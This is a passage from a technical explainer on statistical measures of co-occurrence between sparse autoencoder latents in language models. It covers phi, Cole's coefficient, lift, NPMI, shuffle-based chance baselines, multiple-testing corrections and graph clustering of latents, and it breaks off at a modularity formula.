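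One of Levinson's examples illustrates the ceiling. An ordinary SAE for Gemma 2 9B had a latent for the word "flash" in the sense of a sudden, brief occurrence, and the SAE trained with the penalty had a separate latent for Adobe Flash. Phi between the two was 0.173, which Levinson attributes to the rarity of the software sense. This is also the highest phi possible when one latent fires 3 per cent as often as the other. The Adobe latent could therefore fire only when the general one does, or it could be more frequent and overlap with it only in part.

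### Corrections for firing rates

One remedy is to divide by the ceiling. Cole's coefficient, which Pohle and colleagues recommend, divides the difference between observed and expected co-occurrence by the largest difference that the firing rates allow. For a positive association this is

$$C_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i\,p_j}{\min(p_i, p_j) - p_i\,p_j} = \frac{O_{ij} - \max(p_i, p_j)}{1 - \max(p_i, p_j)}.$$

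For a negative association, the denominator is the largest shortfall that the rates allow, so complete exclusion gives $-1$. The coefficient is 0.90 for the nested pair, 0.10 for the rare pair and $-1$ for the exclusive pair.

The choice of starting coefficient makes little difference. *On Association Coefficients for 2×2 Tables* (Warrens, 2008) considers a family of measures that includes phi and Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between raters. If these measures are rescaled to be 0 at independence and 1 at their maximum, they all become Loevinger's H, which equals $C$ for positive associations.

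The second form of the equation shows why overlap works well for rare latents. If the more frequent latent fires on 1 per cent of tokens, the correction reduces an overlap of 0.9 only to 0.899. If it fires on half of them, the correction reduces an overlap of 0.5 to 0. Overlap alone is therefore a good approximation for token counts of rare latents, but a poor one for dense latents or for counts over whole documents.

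Another remedy is the odds ratio, which multiplies the tokens where the latents agree and divides by those where they differ:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{n_{11}\,n_{00}}{n_{10}\,n_{01}}.$$

The subscripts show whether each latent is active (1) or inactive (0). Yule's Q, the other measure that Pohle and colleagues favor, is $(\text{OR}-1)/(\text{OR}+1)$. In the smallpox example, Q is 0.86 and Cole's coefficient is 0.83. But for SAE latents, Q tends to fall close to its limits. It is 0.998 for the nested pair and 0.984 for the rare pair, even though the two pairs differ greatly in how much their latents overlap.

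Taking the logarithm of the odds ratio spreads them out again, to 6.9 and 4.8. Mainali and colleagues recommend this log odds ratio, which they call $\alpha$. In their model, one species has one probability of occupying a site where the other is present and another probability where it is absent, and $\alpha$ compares the two. They estimate $\alpha$ while holding fixed the number of sites each species occupies. Under independence, the estimates center on zero whether the species are common or rare.

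Cole's coefficient is low for two latents that share a tenth of their firings, even if that is 100 times more than expected by chance. The log odds ratio becomes infinite whenever a cell of the table is empty, and with rare latents the joint cell is often empty only because the sample is too small.

Mainali and colleagues developed their measure, $\alpha$, because Jaccard similarity also has a floor, which is above zero when latents are common enough. Suppose two latents each occur in 80 of 100 documents. They must share at least 60, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.6 even when they overlap as little as possible. Two latents that each occur in 40 documents and share 30 also score 0.6, although independence predicts that they would share only 16. Mainali and colleagues reanalyzed plant records from 16 islands in the Tuscan Archipelago and found that replacing Jaccard with $\alpha$ reversed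 a published finding that plant communities were more stable on more isolated islands. SAE latents are usually too rare for the floor to matter when counted by token, but they are often common enough when counted by block or document.

### Exclusion and rarity

If the rates of two latents add up to less than 1, the lowest possible value of phi occurs when they never fire together:

$$\phi_{\min} = -\sqrt{\frac{p_i\,p_j}{(1-p_i)(1-p_j)}} \approx -\sqrt{p_i\,p_j}.$$

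For two latents that each fire on 1 per cent of tokens, the minimum correlation is about $-0.01$, when they never fire together. The formula for the minimum depends on how common the attributes are, so one taken from another source may not apply to rare latents. *Network constraints on the mixing patterns of binary node metadata* (2019) derives the minimum for common attributes, where the joint-absence count reaches zero first. For these latents, that formula would give $-99$, which is impossible because a correlation can't be below $-1$.

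In the GPT-2 large SAEs that Levinson studied, about 76 per cent of latent pairs had a negative phi, and the median phi was roughly $-0.0005$. Even a value this close to zero can reflect a large shortfall in joint firings, depending on the latents' firing rates. With 64 of 20,480 latents active on an average token, the mean firing rate is 0.0031. For two latents with that rate, a phi of $-0.0005$ means about 16 per cent fewer joint firings than expected, or a lift of 0.84. For two latents that each fire on one token in 2,000, the same phi means that they never fire together, so their lift is 0.

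Lift has the opposite bias. *Characterization and reduction of variability in selection based on effect-size* (2016) compared such measures on diseases that occur in the same patients. It found that the ratio of observed to expected cases (lift) tended to be higher for pairs of diseases with a low expected count, while phi tended to be higher for pairs with a high one. We would expect this from the approximation $\phi \approx \sqrt{p_i p_j}\,(\text{lift} - 1)$.

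Because of this bias, sorting by lift puts many chance coincidences between rare latents at the top of the list. Two latents that each fire on 100 of a million tokens, but together on only one, have a lift of 100, the same as the rare pair, but a phi of only 0.01. Their NPMI is 0.33, so normalizing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. NPMI needs a minimum expected count too, and neither measure replaces a test of how often chance alone would produce the result.

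### NPMI against conditional occurrence

Jiang and colleagues compared NPMI with conditional occurrence (the overlap coefficient) while looking for surprising links between concepts in text. They used an SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, and sampled a million pairs of latents from 5,000 texts in the Pile. They plotted each measure against how similar the two latents' labels were in meaning. Latents with similar labels should occur together, so the interesting pairs were those with a high association but dissimilar labels.

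More pairs had a high conditional occurrence than a high NPMI, which made it harder to choose a cutoff for separating the interesting pairs from the rest. The researchers therefore mainly used NPMI. They note that conditional occurrence doesn't control for how frequent each latent is. If a latent occurs in 70 per cent of documents, every unrelated latent has a conditional occurrence of about 0.7 with it, but an NPMI of about 0.

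This comparison was about convenience in searching and doesn't show that NPMI measures dependence more accurately. Conditional occurrence is easier to interpret, and Jiang and colleagues value it for links that run mainly in one direction. For pairs of concepts proposed by a language model, they list the conditional probability in each direction along with the NPMI. In the Pile, 90 per cent of the texts that analyzed geographic or demographic data also contained statistical analysis or quantitative findings, but only 8 per cent of the texts with such findings analyzed geographic or demographic data. The NPMI for this pair was 0.53, which doesn't show the direction of the link.

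NPMI depends on both conditional probabilities, as we can see by rewriting it:

$$\text{NPMI}_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\log\,[P(i \mid j)\,P(j \mid i)]}{\log p_{ij}}.$$

Swapping the two probabilities leaves the score unchanged, so only listing them separately shows which concept falls within the other. For example, every text in the sample that mentioned specific songs or genres was about music, while 46 per cent of the texts about music mentioned any. For this pair, NPMI was 0.86 and conditional occurrence was 1. The same probabilities give a Jaccard similarity of 0.46 and a phi of about 0.68.

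Software can hide exclusion by reporting an NPMI of 0 for concepts that never occur together. In one row of their results for internet comments, criticism of media bias and discussion of Russian interference in elections had conditional probabilities of 0 in both directions and an NPMI of 0. If both concepts occurred in the sample but never together, the limiting value is $-1$. (If one of them never occurred, NPMI is undefined.) Reporting 0 does no harm in a search for positive links, but in a study of independence it would make the strongest possible negative association look like no association.

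### Agreement with the geometry of the decoder

Li and colleagues compared five measures to see which best matched the decoder directions. Their SAE, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, had about 16,000 latents and a mean L0 of 41. They computed simple matching, Jaccard, Dice, overlap and phi for every pair of latents from their block counts on Pile text.

They then applied spectral clustering, which divides a graph into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. They called the groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain. This step did not use the decoder directions. When they used phi and divided the latents into two lobes, one lobe contained latents active mainly on code and mathematics, and the other contained latents active on English text. With three lobes, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers. All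 five measures produced a lobe for code and mathematics.

The researchers compared the lobes with the geometry in two ways. First, they clustered the latents again by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then measured the mutual information between these clusters and the lobes, corrected for chance agreement. Second, they trained a classifier on 80 per cent of the latents to predict each latent's lobe from its direction, and tested it on the rest. Phi gave the best agreement in both comparisons.

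To check that the agreement wasn't accidental, they shuffled the labels of the geometric clusters. The real agreement was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled results. They also tested the classifier on random directions, and its accuracy on the real decoder directions was 74 standard deviations higher. These results are strong evidence that co-occurrence and geometry are related. They don't show how strong the relation is, because with 16,000 latents chance agreement varies so little that even a modest relation would be many standard deviations above it. Both tests used only the lobes based on phi, so they don't show whether phi is significantly better than Jaccard.

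Phi, PMI, NPMI and Cole's coefficient are all 0 for exactly the same pairs, the independent ones, where $p_{ij} = p_i\,p_j$. They differ in how they score the other pairs. The independence condition doesn't involve the decoder directions, so comparing the measures with decoder geometry can't show that phi, or any of the others, is the right one for testing independence.

Decoder geometry and co-occurrence can also disagree completely. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, even when reconstruction is exact, two latents can have identical decoder directions but never be active together, or perpendicular directions but perfectly matching activations. The proof concerns latents from two SAEs, but such cases are easy to construct within one. An SAE might split a single direction between two latents, one for French text and one for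 English. Or the model might always use two perpendicular directions together, in fixed proportion, and the SAE might give each its own latent.

Phi may match the geometry well because phi and cosine similarity are both highest for near-copies. Two latents with nearly the same direction and similar firing rates can reach a high phi, but a narrow latent that fires only when a broad one does can't. Li and colleagues found that latents with similar directions tend to have a higher phi than random pairs, more clearly at layer 12 than at layer 0. But they counted co-occurrence in 256-token blocks, so part of the agreement could come from latents that fire on the same subject without firing on the same token.

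### Which measure for which question

The measure should follow from the question, and some questions need more than one number:

| Question | Measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| How far is a pair from independence? | Lift or PMI, with the expected count | One coincidence between rare latents can give a huge lift |
| Does one latent fire only where another does? | Both conditional probabilities | Compare each with the other latent's overall firing rate |
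| Do two latents avoid each other? | Lift or Cole's coefficient | A count of zero means little if the expected count is small |
| Are two latents near-copies? | Jaccard or phi | A low score doesn't rule out nesting |
| Which pairs in a long list deserve a closer look? | NPMI, with a minimum expected count | Its ceiling falls when firing rates differ |
| Is the association stronger in one pair than in another with different firing rates? | Log odds ratio | It is infinite if a cell is empty |

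Lift, reported with its expected count, is the most direct measure for studying whether latents are independent in general. The two conditional probabilities also reveal nested pairs, which an average of phi would hide. Simple matching is of little use for any of these questions when the latents are sparse. Every measure in the table can be computed from $N$, $n_i$, $n_j$ and $n_{ij}$, so publishing these counts lets others calculate whichever one they need.

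## Setting the chance baseline

Lift and phi both compare how often two latents fire together with $p_i\,p_j$, the product of their firing rates. This is the rate expected if each latent fired at random across all tokens, independently of the other. Other baselines can also preserve how many latents are active on each token or how often each latent fires in each document. The same pair can therefore co-occur more than chance under one baseline and less than chance under another.

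Suppose recipes make up 1 per cent of the tokens in a sample. Two latents fire only in recipes. Within each recipe, each latent fires on a tenth of the tokens, independently of the other. Each has a firing rate of 0.001 across the sample, and they fire together on one token in 10,000, which is 100 times the product of their rates. But if the researcher shuffles each latent's firings only among the tokens of the same document, the expected number of joint firings equals the observed number. The latents' strong dependence across the sample comes entirely from their shared subject.

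### How the number of active latents limits the covariances

Let $K = \sum_i s_i$ be the number of latents active on a token. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances, including each variable's covariance with itself:

$$\operatorname{Var}(K) = \sum_i \operatorname{Var}(s_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \operatorname{Cov}(s_i, s_j).$$

An on/off variable has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, so

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \operatorname{Cov}(s_i, s_j) = \operatorname{Var}(K) - \sum_i p_i(1-p_i).$$

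The sum on the left runs over ordered pairs, so it counts each pair twice. The identity holds exactly in any sample and for any SAE, as long as the same cutoff determines both $s_i$ and $K$.

In a small example, four latents each fire on half of the tokens, and all sets of active latents of the same size are equally likely. The product $p_i\,p_j$ is 1/4 for every pair, and $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$ is 1.

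| Active latents per token | Var(K) | Joint firing rate of each pair | Covariance of each pair | Sum over 12 ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 0 | 1/6 | −1/12 | −1 |
| 1 or 3, equally often | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 4, equally often | 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3 |

A TopK SAE corresponds to the first row. It keeps $k$ latents on every token, so $\operatorname{Var}(K) = 0$ and the covariances must add up to a negative number whatever the text contains. A cutoff above zero lets $K$ vary again. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives this design's built-in assumption about supports, which is that, given the number of active latents, every set of that size is equally likely. If real supports followed it, every pair in an SAE of width $m$ would have a phi of $-1/(m-1)$, and its joint firings would fall below the product of the two firing rates by a fraction of about $1/k$. With 16,384 latents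 and $k = 64$, phi would be $-0.00006$ and the shortfall 1.6 per cent. With $k = 8$, the shortfall would be about 12 per cent.

Variation in $K$, the number of latents active on a token, raises the covariances. For the same dictionary with an average of 64 active latents, a standard deviation of 8 is enough to bring the average covariance back to about zero. If half of the tokens had 32 active latents and half had 96, pairs of latents would fire together an average of 23 per cent more often than the product of their firing rates, even if no two latents had any particular connection. $K$ can vary this much in real SAEs. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one of their SAEs used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The smallest counts came from the marker at the beginning of a text.

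A version of the identity for one latent shows which latents this affects most:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \operatorname{Cov}(s_i, s_j) = p_i\,\big(E[K \mid s_i = 1] - E[K]\big) - p_i(1-p_i).$$

A latent that fires mainly on tokens with many active latents has positive total covariance with the other latents in the dictionary. Computing the mean of $K$ over the tokens where each latent fires takes little compute, and the result is worth publishing with the firing rates.

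### Which totals to keep

Ecologists have argued about chance baselines since the 1970s. They record species in a table with a row for each species, a column for each site and a 1 wherever a species is present. Gotelli (2000), in *Null Model Analysis of Species Co-occurrence Patterns*, traces the dispute to 1975, when Diamond reported that some bird species in the Bismarck Archipelago never shared an island. Diamond took this as evidence of rules about which species can live together. Connor and Simberloff replied in 1979 that random tables with the same row and column totals often showed similar patterns.

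In an SAE, latents correspond to species and tokens to sites. A row total is $n_i$, the number of times a latent fires, and a column total is $K$. Gotelli compared nine baselines, which combine three ways of treating the row totals (keeping them exactly, matching them on average or ignoring them) with the same three for the column totals. The three that kept the row totals exactly were safe from false positives. An SAE baseline should therefore keep each latent's firing rate, so it can't treat all supports of the same size as equally likely.

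It is harder to decide whether to keep the column totals as well. Keeping them accounts for the fact that any pair is more likely to fire together on a token with 100 active latents than on one with 10. However, $K$ may be high on some tokens because associated latents fire together there. If ten latents always fire as a group, they add ten to $K$ whenever they appear, so keeping $K$ fixed treats part of their association as chance. Critics of Connor and Simberloff similarly objected that keeping both totals hides real patterns. The product is the right baseline for testing independence, but a baseline that keeps both totals is better for finding pairs with a specific connection.

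A small example shows how far the two baselines can differ. *A Fast MCMC for the Uniform Sampling of Binary Matrices* (Wang, 2019) lists all five three-by-three binary tables whose row totals are 1, 2 and 1 and whose column totals are the same. If the rows are latents and the columns are tokens, the first and third latents fire together in only one of the five tables, so their expected joint count is 0.2. The product gives $1 \times 1/3$, or 0.33. Every table contains exactly one joint firing, because only one token has two active latents, so the expected counts over all three pairs add up to 1 when both sets of totals are kept. Under the product, they add up to 1.67.

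A token with $K$ active latents contains $K(K-1)/2$ joint firings, so a shuffle that keeps every token's count can change which pairs fire together but not the total number of joint firings. The variance ratio, a measure used in ecology, is $\operatorname{Var}(K)$ divided by $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$. Because $\operatorname{Var}(K)$ equals that sum plus twice the sum of the pairwise covariances, a ratio above 1 means positive covariance on average. According to the documentation of *v_ratio*, a function that computes it, the ratio depends only on the row and column totals, so a shuffle that keeps both can't test it.

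For rare latents in a large dictionary, there is a simple approximation to the expected joint count with both totals kept. Spread each latent's firings over tokens in proportion to $K$, and take one off $K$ for the second latent because the first already occupies a place:

$$E_{ij} \approx \frac{n_i\,n_j}{N} \cdot \frac{E[K(K-1)]}{E[K]^2}.$$

The second fraction is the same for every pair, so holding each token's number of active latents fixed leaves the ranking by lift almost unchanged but changes the lift expected by chance. When half of the tokens have 32 active latents and half have 96, the lift expected by chance is 1.23. A pair with a lift of 1.1 therefore co-occurs more often than the product of its two latents' firing rates, but less often than this baseline.

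| What the researcher keeps | Expected joint firings |
|---|---|
| Firing rates | $n_i n_j / N$ |
| Firing rates and each token's count | $n_i n_j / N$ times the factor above, if both latents are rare |
| Each latent's firings in each document | $n_i n_j / N$ within each document, added up |

Shuffling firings within a document still breaks up runs of consecutive firings. *CANNs* (2026), a neuroscience toolkit, avoids this by shifting each neuron's whole record in time by a separate random amount. This preserves the neuron's firing rate and bursts but destroys precise coordination with other neurons. The same method would work for latents within a document, although it wouldn't preserve the number of latents that fire on each token.

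### Shuffling with both totals fixed

The approximation gives only the average joint count. To see how much the count varies by chance, the researcher needs random tables with the same row and column totals. The classic method, which Wang describes, is the swap algorithm:

1. Start with the observed table of latents and tokens.
2. Pick two latents and two tokens at random, and look at the four cells where they meet.
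3. If each latent is active on exactly one of the two tokens, and not on the same one, exchange them. The first latent now fires where the second did, and vice versa.
4. Otherwise, leave the table unchanged, but count the attempt as a step.
5. After many steps, record the joint counts. Continue from there to get the next table.

An exchange leaves all four totals unchanged. The researcher has to count failed attempts too, because some tables allow more exchanges than others. One of Wang's five tables can turn into any of the other four, while each of the rest can turn into only three. Counting only successful exchanges would make that one table come up 25 per cent of the time instead of 20.

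The algorithm is slow when most cells are 0. In a table of finches on the Galápagos islands, Wang found that only about 3 per cent of the possible choices of four cells allowed an exchange. For latents that each fire on a fraction $p = 64/16{,}384$ of tokens, the share is about $2p^2$, or one in 33,000. A sample of 2.048 million tokens with 64 active latents on each contains 131 million firings, so moving each one once would take about two trillion attempts. Wang's own algorithm searches for suitable cells instead of picking all four at random. By the same reasoning, it would succeed about once in 128 attempts on such a table.

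Trades are faster still. A trade takes two tokens, sets aside the latents active on both, and pools the latents active on only one. It then shuffles the pool and deals it back out so that each token gets as many latents as it put in. *fastball* (Godard and Neal, 2021) gives a version whose running time is proportional to the length of the lists. The exact number of trades needed for a properly random table is unknown, but the paper cites experiments in which five per row were typically enough. For the sample above, with tokens as the rows, that means about 10 million trades on lists of 64 latents. Recounting the joint firings, with each pair counted once, takes about 4.1 billion additions, which is more work than the shuffling.

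Another method takes less computation but keeps the row and column totals only on average. It fills each cell independently with a probability based on those totals, which gives the distribution of every joint count without shuffling. Neal, Domagalski and Sagan (2021), in *Comparing Alternatives to the Fixed Degree Sequence Model for Extracting the Backbone*, found that this makes the test more conservative, because the totals also vary. In their data on 100 firms, 26 had offices in both Milan and Paris. The chance of at least that many was 0.0033 with exact totals but 0.0275 with average totals, so the link passed their threshold of 0.025 only with exact totals.

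They also compared exact totals with a baseline that kept only the row totals, which is the exact version of the product baseline. The two baselines selected sets of significant links with a Jaccard similarity of 0.19 when a few columns had very high totals and most had low ones, and 0.86 when the column totals clustered around a typical value. The choice of baseline therefore matters most for an SAE whose token counts have a long upper tail.

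Even a single shuffled table can improve a comparison. Clarke and colleagues compared the distributions of observed joint counts and of the products, and found that the observed distribution was broader in both directions. But only the observed counts contain random scatter, so even independent latents would show some broadening. A histogram from a shuffled table contains the same kind of scatter, so any difference between it and the observed histogram would be real.

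### Testing hundreds of millions of pairs

A dictionary of 20,480 latents has about 209 million pairs. If all of them were independent, a test at the 5 per cent level would flag about 10 million. The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each pair needs a p-value below $2.4 \times 10^{-10}$, which corresponds to a joint count about 6.3 standard errors from its expected value. Rare pairs can hardly meet this threshold. A pair with an expected count of 2 would need 17 joint firings, and a pair that never fires together would need an expected count of about 23.

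Controlling the false discovery rate is less severe. This is the expected share of chance results among the pairs that the test flags. The standard procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, works as follows for $M$ pairs and a tolerated share $q$:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank $r$ at which the p-value is no greater than $qr/M$.
3. Flag the first $r$ pairs.

With $q = 0.05$ and 10 million flagged pairs, the cutoff is about 0.0024, ten million times the Bonferroni cutoff. Up to about 500,000 of the flagged pairs could still be due to chance. The procedure's guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, but tests on pairs that share a latent may meet neither condition. A version that allows any dependence is about 20 times stricter with this many tests.

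Shuffles alone can't produce very small p-values because, as *CANNs* points out, the smallest possible p-value with $S$ shuffles is $1/(S+1)$. Meeting the Bonferroni cutoff for one pair would take more than four billion shuffles. Godard and Neal calculated that even at the 5 per cent level, they needed 164,710 random tables to judge the links between 102 US senators who had sponsored 5,086 bills.

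Pooling the pairs is more efficient, because one shuffled table contains 209 million pairs that fire together only by chance, given the totals. Suppose 200,000 pairs in the real data have a lift above 3 and an expected count of at least 5, while an average shuffled table has 1,000 such pairs. The false discovery rate at that cutoff is then about 0.5 per cent, and a few dozen shuffles are enough to estimate it.

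A statistically significant association may still be too small to matter. For independent latents, phi has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.00017 with 35 million tokens. A phi of 0.0011 would therefore pass the Bonferroni test, even though for two latents that each fire on 5 per cent of tokens it means only 2 per cent more joint firings than expected. With enough text, almost any departure from independence becomes significant, so the share of significant pairs depends on the sample size as well as on the SAE.

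It is better to decide beforehand what counts as a large departure from chance, such as a lift below 0.5 or above 2. The researcher can then draw 10,000 pairs of latents at random and resample documents to get a range for each pair's lift. The results can be reported as the share of ranges that lie entirely outside those limits, the share that lie entirely inside, and the share that cross a limit and are therefore inconclusive. Ten thousand pairs are enough to estimate each share to within about one percentage point.

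### The phi distribution in GPT-2 large

Levinson trained a GPT-2 large SAE without the added penalty and measured phi for pairs of its latents on 35 million tokens. Phi was negative for 75.7 per cent of pairs, and the median was about $-0.0005$. The most strongly associated pairs reached about 0.13, and this long positive tail made the mean slightly positive.

Independent latents have a phi of zero however rarely they fire, so sparsity alone doesn't make most pairs negative. Levinson writes that it does so "by construction", because a sparse code can't make many pairs positive at once. Fixing $K$, the number of latents active on each token, would have this effect, but these were BatchTopK SAEs, which fix only the average, at 64. For the co-occurrence counts, Levinson also replaced the batch rule with a constant threshold for each latent, chosen to match its usual firing rate. $K$ could therefore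 vary from token to token, so the identity doesn't require a negative sum. Even with a fixed $K$ and equal firing rates, the average phi would be only $-0.00005$, a tenth of the median.

Differences in subject matter could explain the pattern better. With ten equally common subjects, for example, each latent might fire in only one, independently of the other latents that fire there. About 90 per cent of pairs would then never fire together, and the other 10 per cent would have a lift of 10. Most pairs would have negative covariance, even though the covariances would add up to about zero.

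Levinson's penalty moved pairs from the positive tail towards zero and left the negative pairs almost unchanged. If the firing rates stayed the same, the identity implies that any fall in total covariance came with a fall in $\operatorname{Var}(K)$. The penalty may have removed groups of latents that fired on the same tokens, or it may have more generally evened out the number of latents active on each token. Comparing each SAE with shuffles that preserve both this number and each latent's firing count would help distinguish these explanations.

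The significance test for the change is much less informative than it looks. Levinson compared absolute phi across all the pairs in two SAEs and got a t-statistic of $-53.1$. But each latent belongs to 20,479 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent observations, and the test doesn't measure how much the result would vary if someone trained the SAEs again. The four other SAEs without the penalty differed from one another by only about 0.00001 in mean absolute phi, but the baseline SAE differed from their average by more than ten times that amount. Levinson also chose the penalty setting partly because it had the lowest mean absolute phi of the nine tested, which makes a lucky result more likely. The six settings with a weaker penalty lowered the mean by 1.5 to 7.5 per cent, while the three with the strongest penalty raised it by 2.6 to 3.8 per cent.

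## Building a co-occurrence graph and finding clusters

Once every pair of latents has an association score, a researcher can treat the dictionary as a graph whose nodes are latents and whose edge weights are the scores. Researchers usually want to find clusters, meaning groups of latents with strong edges among them. Procedures differ in which edges they keep and how they separate groups, so the same joint counts can produce very different clusters.

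### The threshold search

Clarke and colleagues used SAEs for GPT-2 Small, including seven for layer 8 with widths from 768 to 49,152, and Gemma Scope SAEs for four layers of Gemma 2 2B. For each SAE, their procedure was:

1. Run text through the model and record which latents are active on each token.
2. Count how often each pair fires on the same token.
3. Convert the counts to Jaccard similarities, which become the edge weights.
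4. Pick a threshold and delete every edge with a lower weight.
5. Find the connected components, which are groups of latents linked to one another directly or through other latents.
6. If the largest component has more than 200 latents, raise the threshold. Otherwise, lower it. Repeat as a binary search, halving the remaining range each time.
7. Treat every component of two or more latents as a cluster, and call the remaining latents isolated.

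The search works because deleting edges can only split components, so the largest component never grows as the threshold rises.

Clarke and colleagues chose Jaccard similarity because a few latents fire on very many tokens, and raw counts would connect these latents to almost every other latent. Even with Jaccard weights, the graph had very many weak edges, so they needed a threshold to remove them. In Gemma 2 2B, the beginning-of-text marker pushed this threshold so high that it also removed edges between latents that fire together on ordinary words.

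### The search on seven latents

Suppose seven latents, A to G, have the following Jaccard similarities, and all other pairs have a similarity of zero:

| Pair | A–B | D–E | B–C | A–C | E–F | C–D | F–G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Suppose the size limit is three latents instead of 200. At a threshold of 0.5, no edges remain, so the threshold can come down. At 0.25, A, B and C form one component, and D and E form another. At 0.125, the edge between C and D returns and joins A through F into one component of six, which is too large. At 0.1875, that edge is gone but the edge between E and F remains, so the clusters are A, B, C and D, E, F. Further steps lower the threshold to just above 0.15 without changing the clusters.

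| Edges kept | Clusters | Isolated | Largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | ABCDEF | G | 6 |
| Above 0.15 | ABC, DEF | G | 3 |
| Above 0.20 | ABC, DE | F, G | 3 |
| Above 0.30 | AB, DE | C, F, G | 2 |

The clusters depend on the size limit. A limit of six would give one cluster, and a limit of two would cut off C and F.

They also depend heavily on the edge between C and D. Suppose C and D each fire on 1,150 tokens and share 300 of them, which gives the similarity of 0.15. If they shared 115 more, which could all come from a single document, the similarity would be 0.22, and the search would have to raise the threshold above 0.22 to keep the two groups apart. This would also delete the edge between E and F, leaving F isolated even though its own firing had not changed.

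### Chains, hubs and isolated latents

When the threshold is just above 0.05, A and F belong to the same cluster even though they never fire together. Statisticians call this chaining, a well-known weakness of single-linkage clustering, which produces the same groups as connected components.

Chaining gets worse in large graphs. If edges fell at random, one component would contain a sizeable share of all the latents as soon as the average latent had more than one edge. In *Two-Dimensional Structural Characterization of Music Genre Communities in Playlist Co-occurrence Networks* (2026), a thresholded network of 4,374 musical artists had 685 components, one with 2,779 artists and the rest averaging just over two. A limit of 200 prevents such a giant component, but only by deleting edges across the whole graph. The limit is 26 per cent of the smallest GPT-2 dictionary and 0.4 per cent of the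 largest, so it constrains the two very differently.

Hubs, which are latents with many edges, can join largely unrelated groups. Among the latents with the most edges, Clarke and colleagues found directions similar to GPT-2's position embeddings, the vectors that mark where a token stands in the text. These latents probably respond to position, so they could link any subjects that appear at the same positions. Very frequent latents also get edges by chance. Two independent latents with firing rate $p$ have an expected Jaccard similarity of about $p/(2-p)$, which exceeds a threshold of 0.15 when both fire on more than 26 per cent of tokens. Very rare latents can also get edges by chance, because two latents that fire twice each and share one token have a similarity of 1/3. Requiring a minimum number of firings removes these edges between rare latents.

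Some hubs are a real part of the structure. In one GPT-2 cluster, seven latents for the days of the week each connect to an eighth, which is the hub. Deleting a hub and finding the components again shows how much of a cluster depends on it. But a star-shaped cluster will always split up in this test, whether or not its hub is a real part of the structure.

Jaccard weights can also break up stars before the search begins. If $s$ narrow latents divide a broad latent's firings equally among themselves, each has a Jaccard similarity of $1/s$ with it. The edges would have a weight of 0.14 with seven narrow latents and 0.02 with 50. A threshold of 0.1 would remove all 50 edges in the second case, isolating the broad latent and every narrow one, even though each narrow latent fires only when the broad one does.

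An isolated latent may still depend on others. It may fire only when a much more frequent latent does, or it may never fire at the same time as some other latents, which gives a Jaccard similarity of zero. Only a small fraction of latents form clusters, but this depends partly on the size limit and is weak evidence that the rest are independent.

Latents with related meanings can also be isolated. In GPT-2 Small, Clarke and colleagues found a cluster of latents for months that lacked the latent for May, which existed but was isolated. In Gemma, a cluster for the words "two" to "ten" lacked "one". They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a direction in the model's activations, to detect number words. The latent for "one" was closer to the probe's direction than any latent in the cluster. It was missing because it rarely fired on the same tokens as other number latents, not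 because the procedure had miscounted.

### Feature families

Another procedure looks specifically for broad latents with narrower ones beneath them. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, call such groups "feature families". They trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and, separately, 153,000 computer science abstracts. One sample is therefore a whole abstract. They kept only latents whose automatically written labels predicted their firing well, and then:

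1. divided the joint count of each pair by the firing count of one latent, which gives a conditional probability $P(j \mid i)$;
2. discarded values below 0.1;
3. built a maximum spanning tree, which keeps the strongest edges that connect the latents without forming a loop;
4. pointed each edge from the more frequent latent (the parent) to the less frequent one (the child);
5. started from each latent without a parent and collected everything below it as a family;
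6. removed the parents and repeated the process, for three rounds in all, dropping near-duplicate families.

Linking latents by conditional probability can keep nested pairs that a Jaccard threshold would lose. But conditional probability doesn't correct for how often a latent fires, so one that fires on more than a tenth of the abstracts can easily become the parent of unrelated latents.

O'Neill and colleagues expected children to fire often with their parent but rarely with each other. To test this, they divided the average number of joint firings between parent and child by the average number between two children. They also arranged the co-occurrence matrix so that each family formed a block, and compared the values inside the blocks with those outside. The medians were:

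| Abstracts | Active latents, width | Parent–child ratio | In-block to off-block ratio | Same, weighted by strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 16 of 3,072 | 10.99 | 5.13 | 5.47 |
| | 32 of 6,144 | 11.75 | 4.72 | 5.87 |
| | 64 of 9,216 | 6.87 | 2.0 | 3.05 |
| Computer science | 16 of 3,072 | 2.44 | 8.35 | 0.89 |
| | 32 of 6,144 | 3.5 | 7.33 | 1.07 |
| | 64 of 9,216 | 1.22 | 1.78 | 2.57 |

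These ratios are hard to interpret without a chance baseline. If a parent and its children all fired independently, the parent–child ratio would equal the parent's firing rate divided by a child's, so a parent that fired 11 times as often as its children would produce a ratio of 11 without any hierarchy. The in-block ratio should also exceed 1 even for noise, because the procedure grouped latents into families because they fired together. In two of the computer science SAEs, the ratio weighted by strength was close to 1. In the third, children fired with each other almost as often as with their parent. The evidence for families is therefore stronger in astrophysics, but measuring how much stronger would require shuffled data.

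### Communities, neighbors and k-means

Community detection algorithms can separate groups even when a few edges connect them. Two common ones, Louvain and Leiden, usually look for the division with the highest modularity:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2W}\sum_{i,j}\left(w_{ij} - \gamma\,\frac{k_i k_j}{2W}\right)\delta_{ij}.$$

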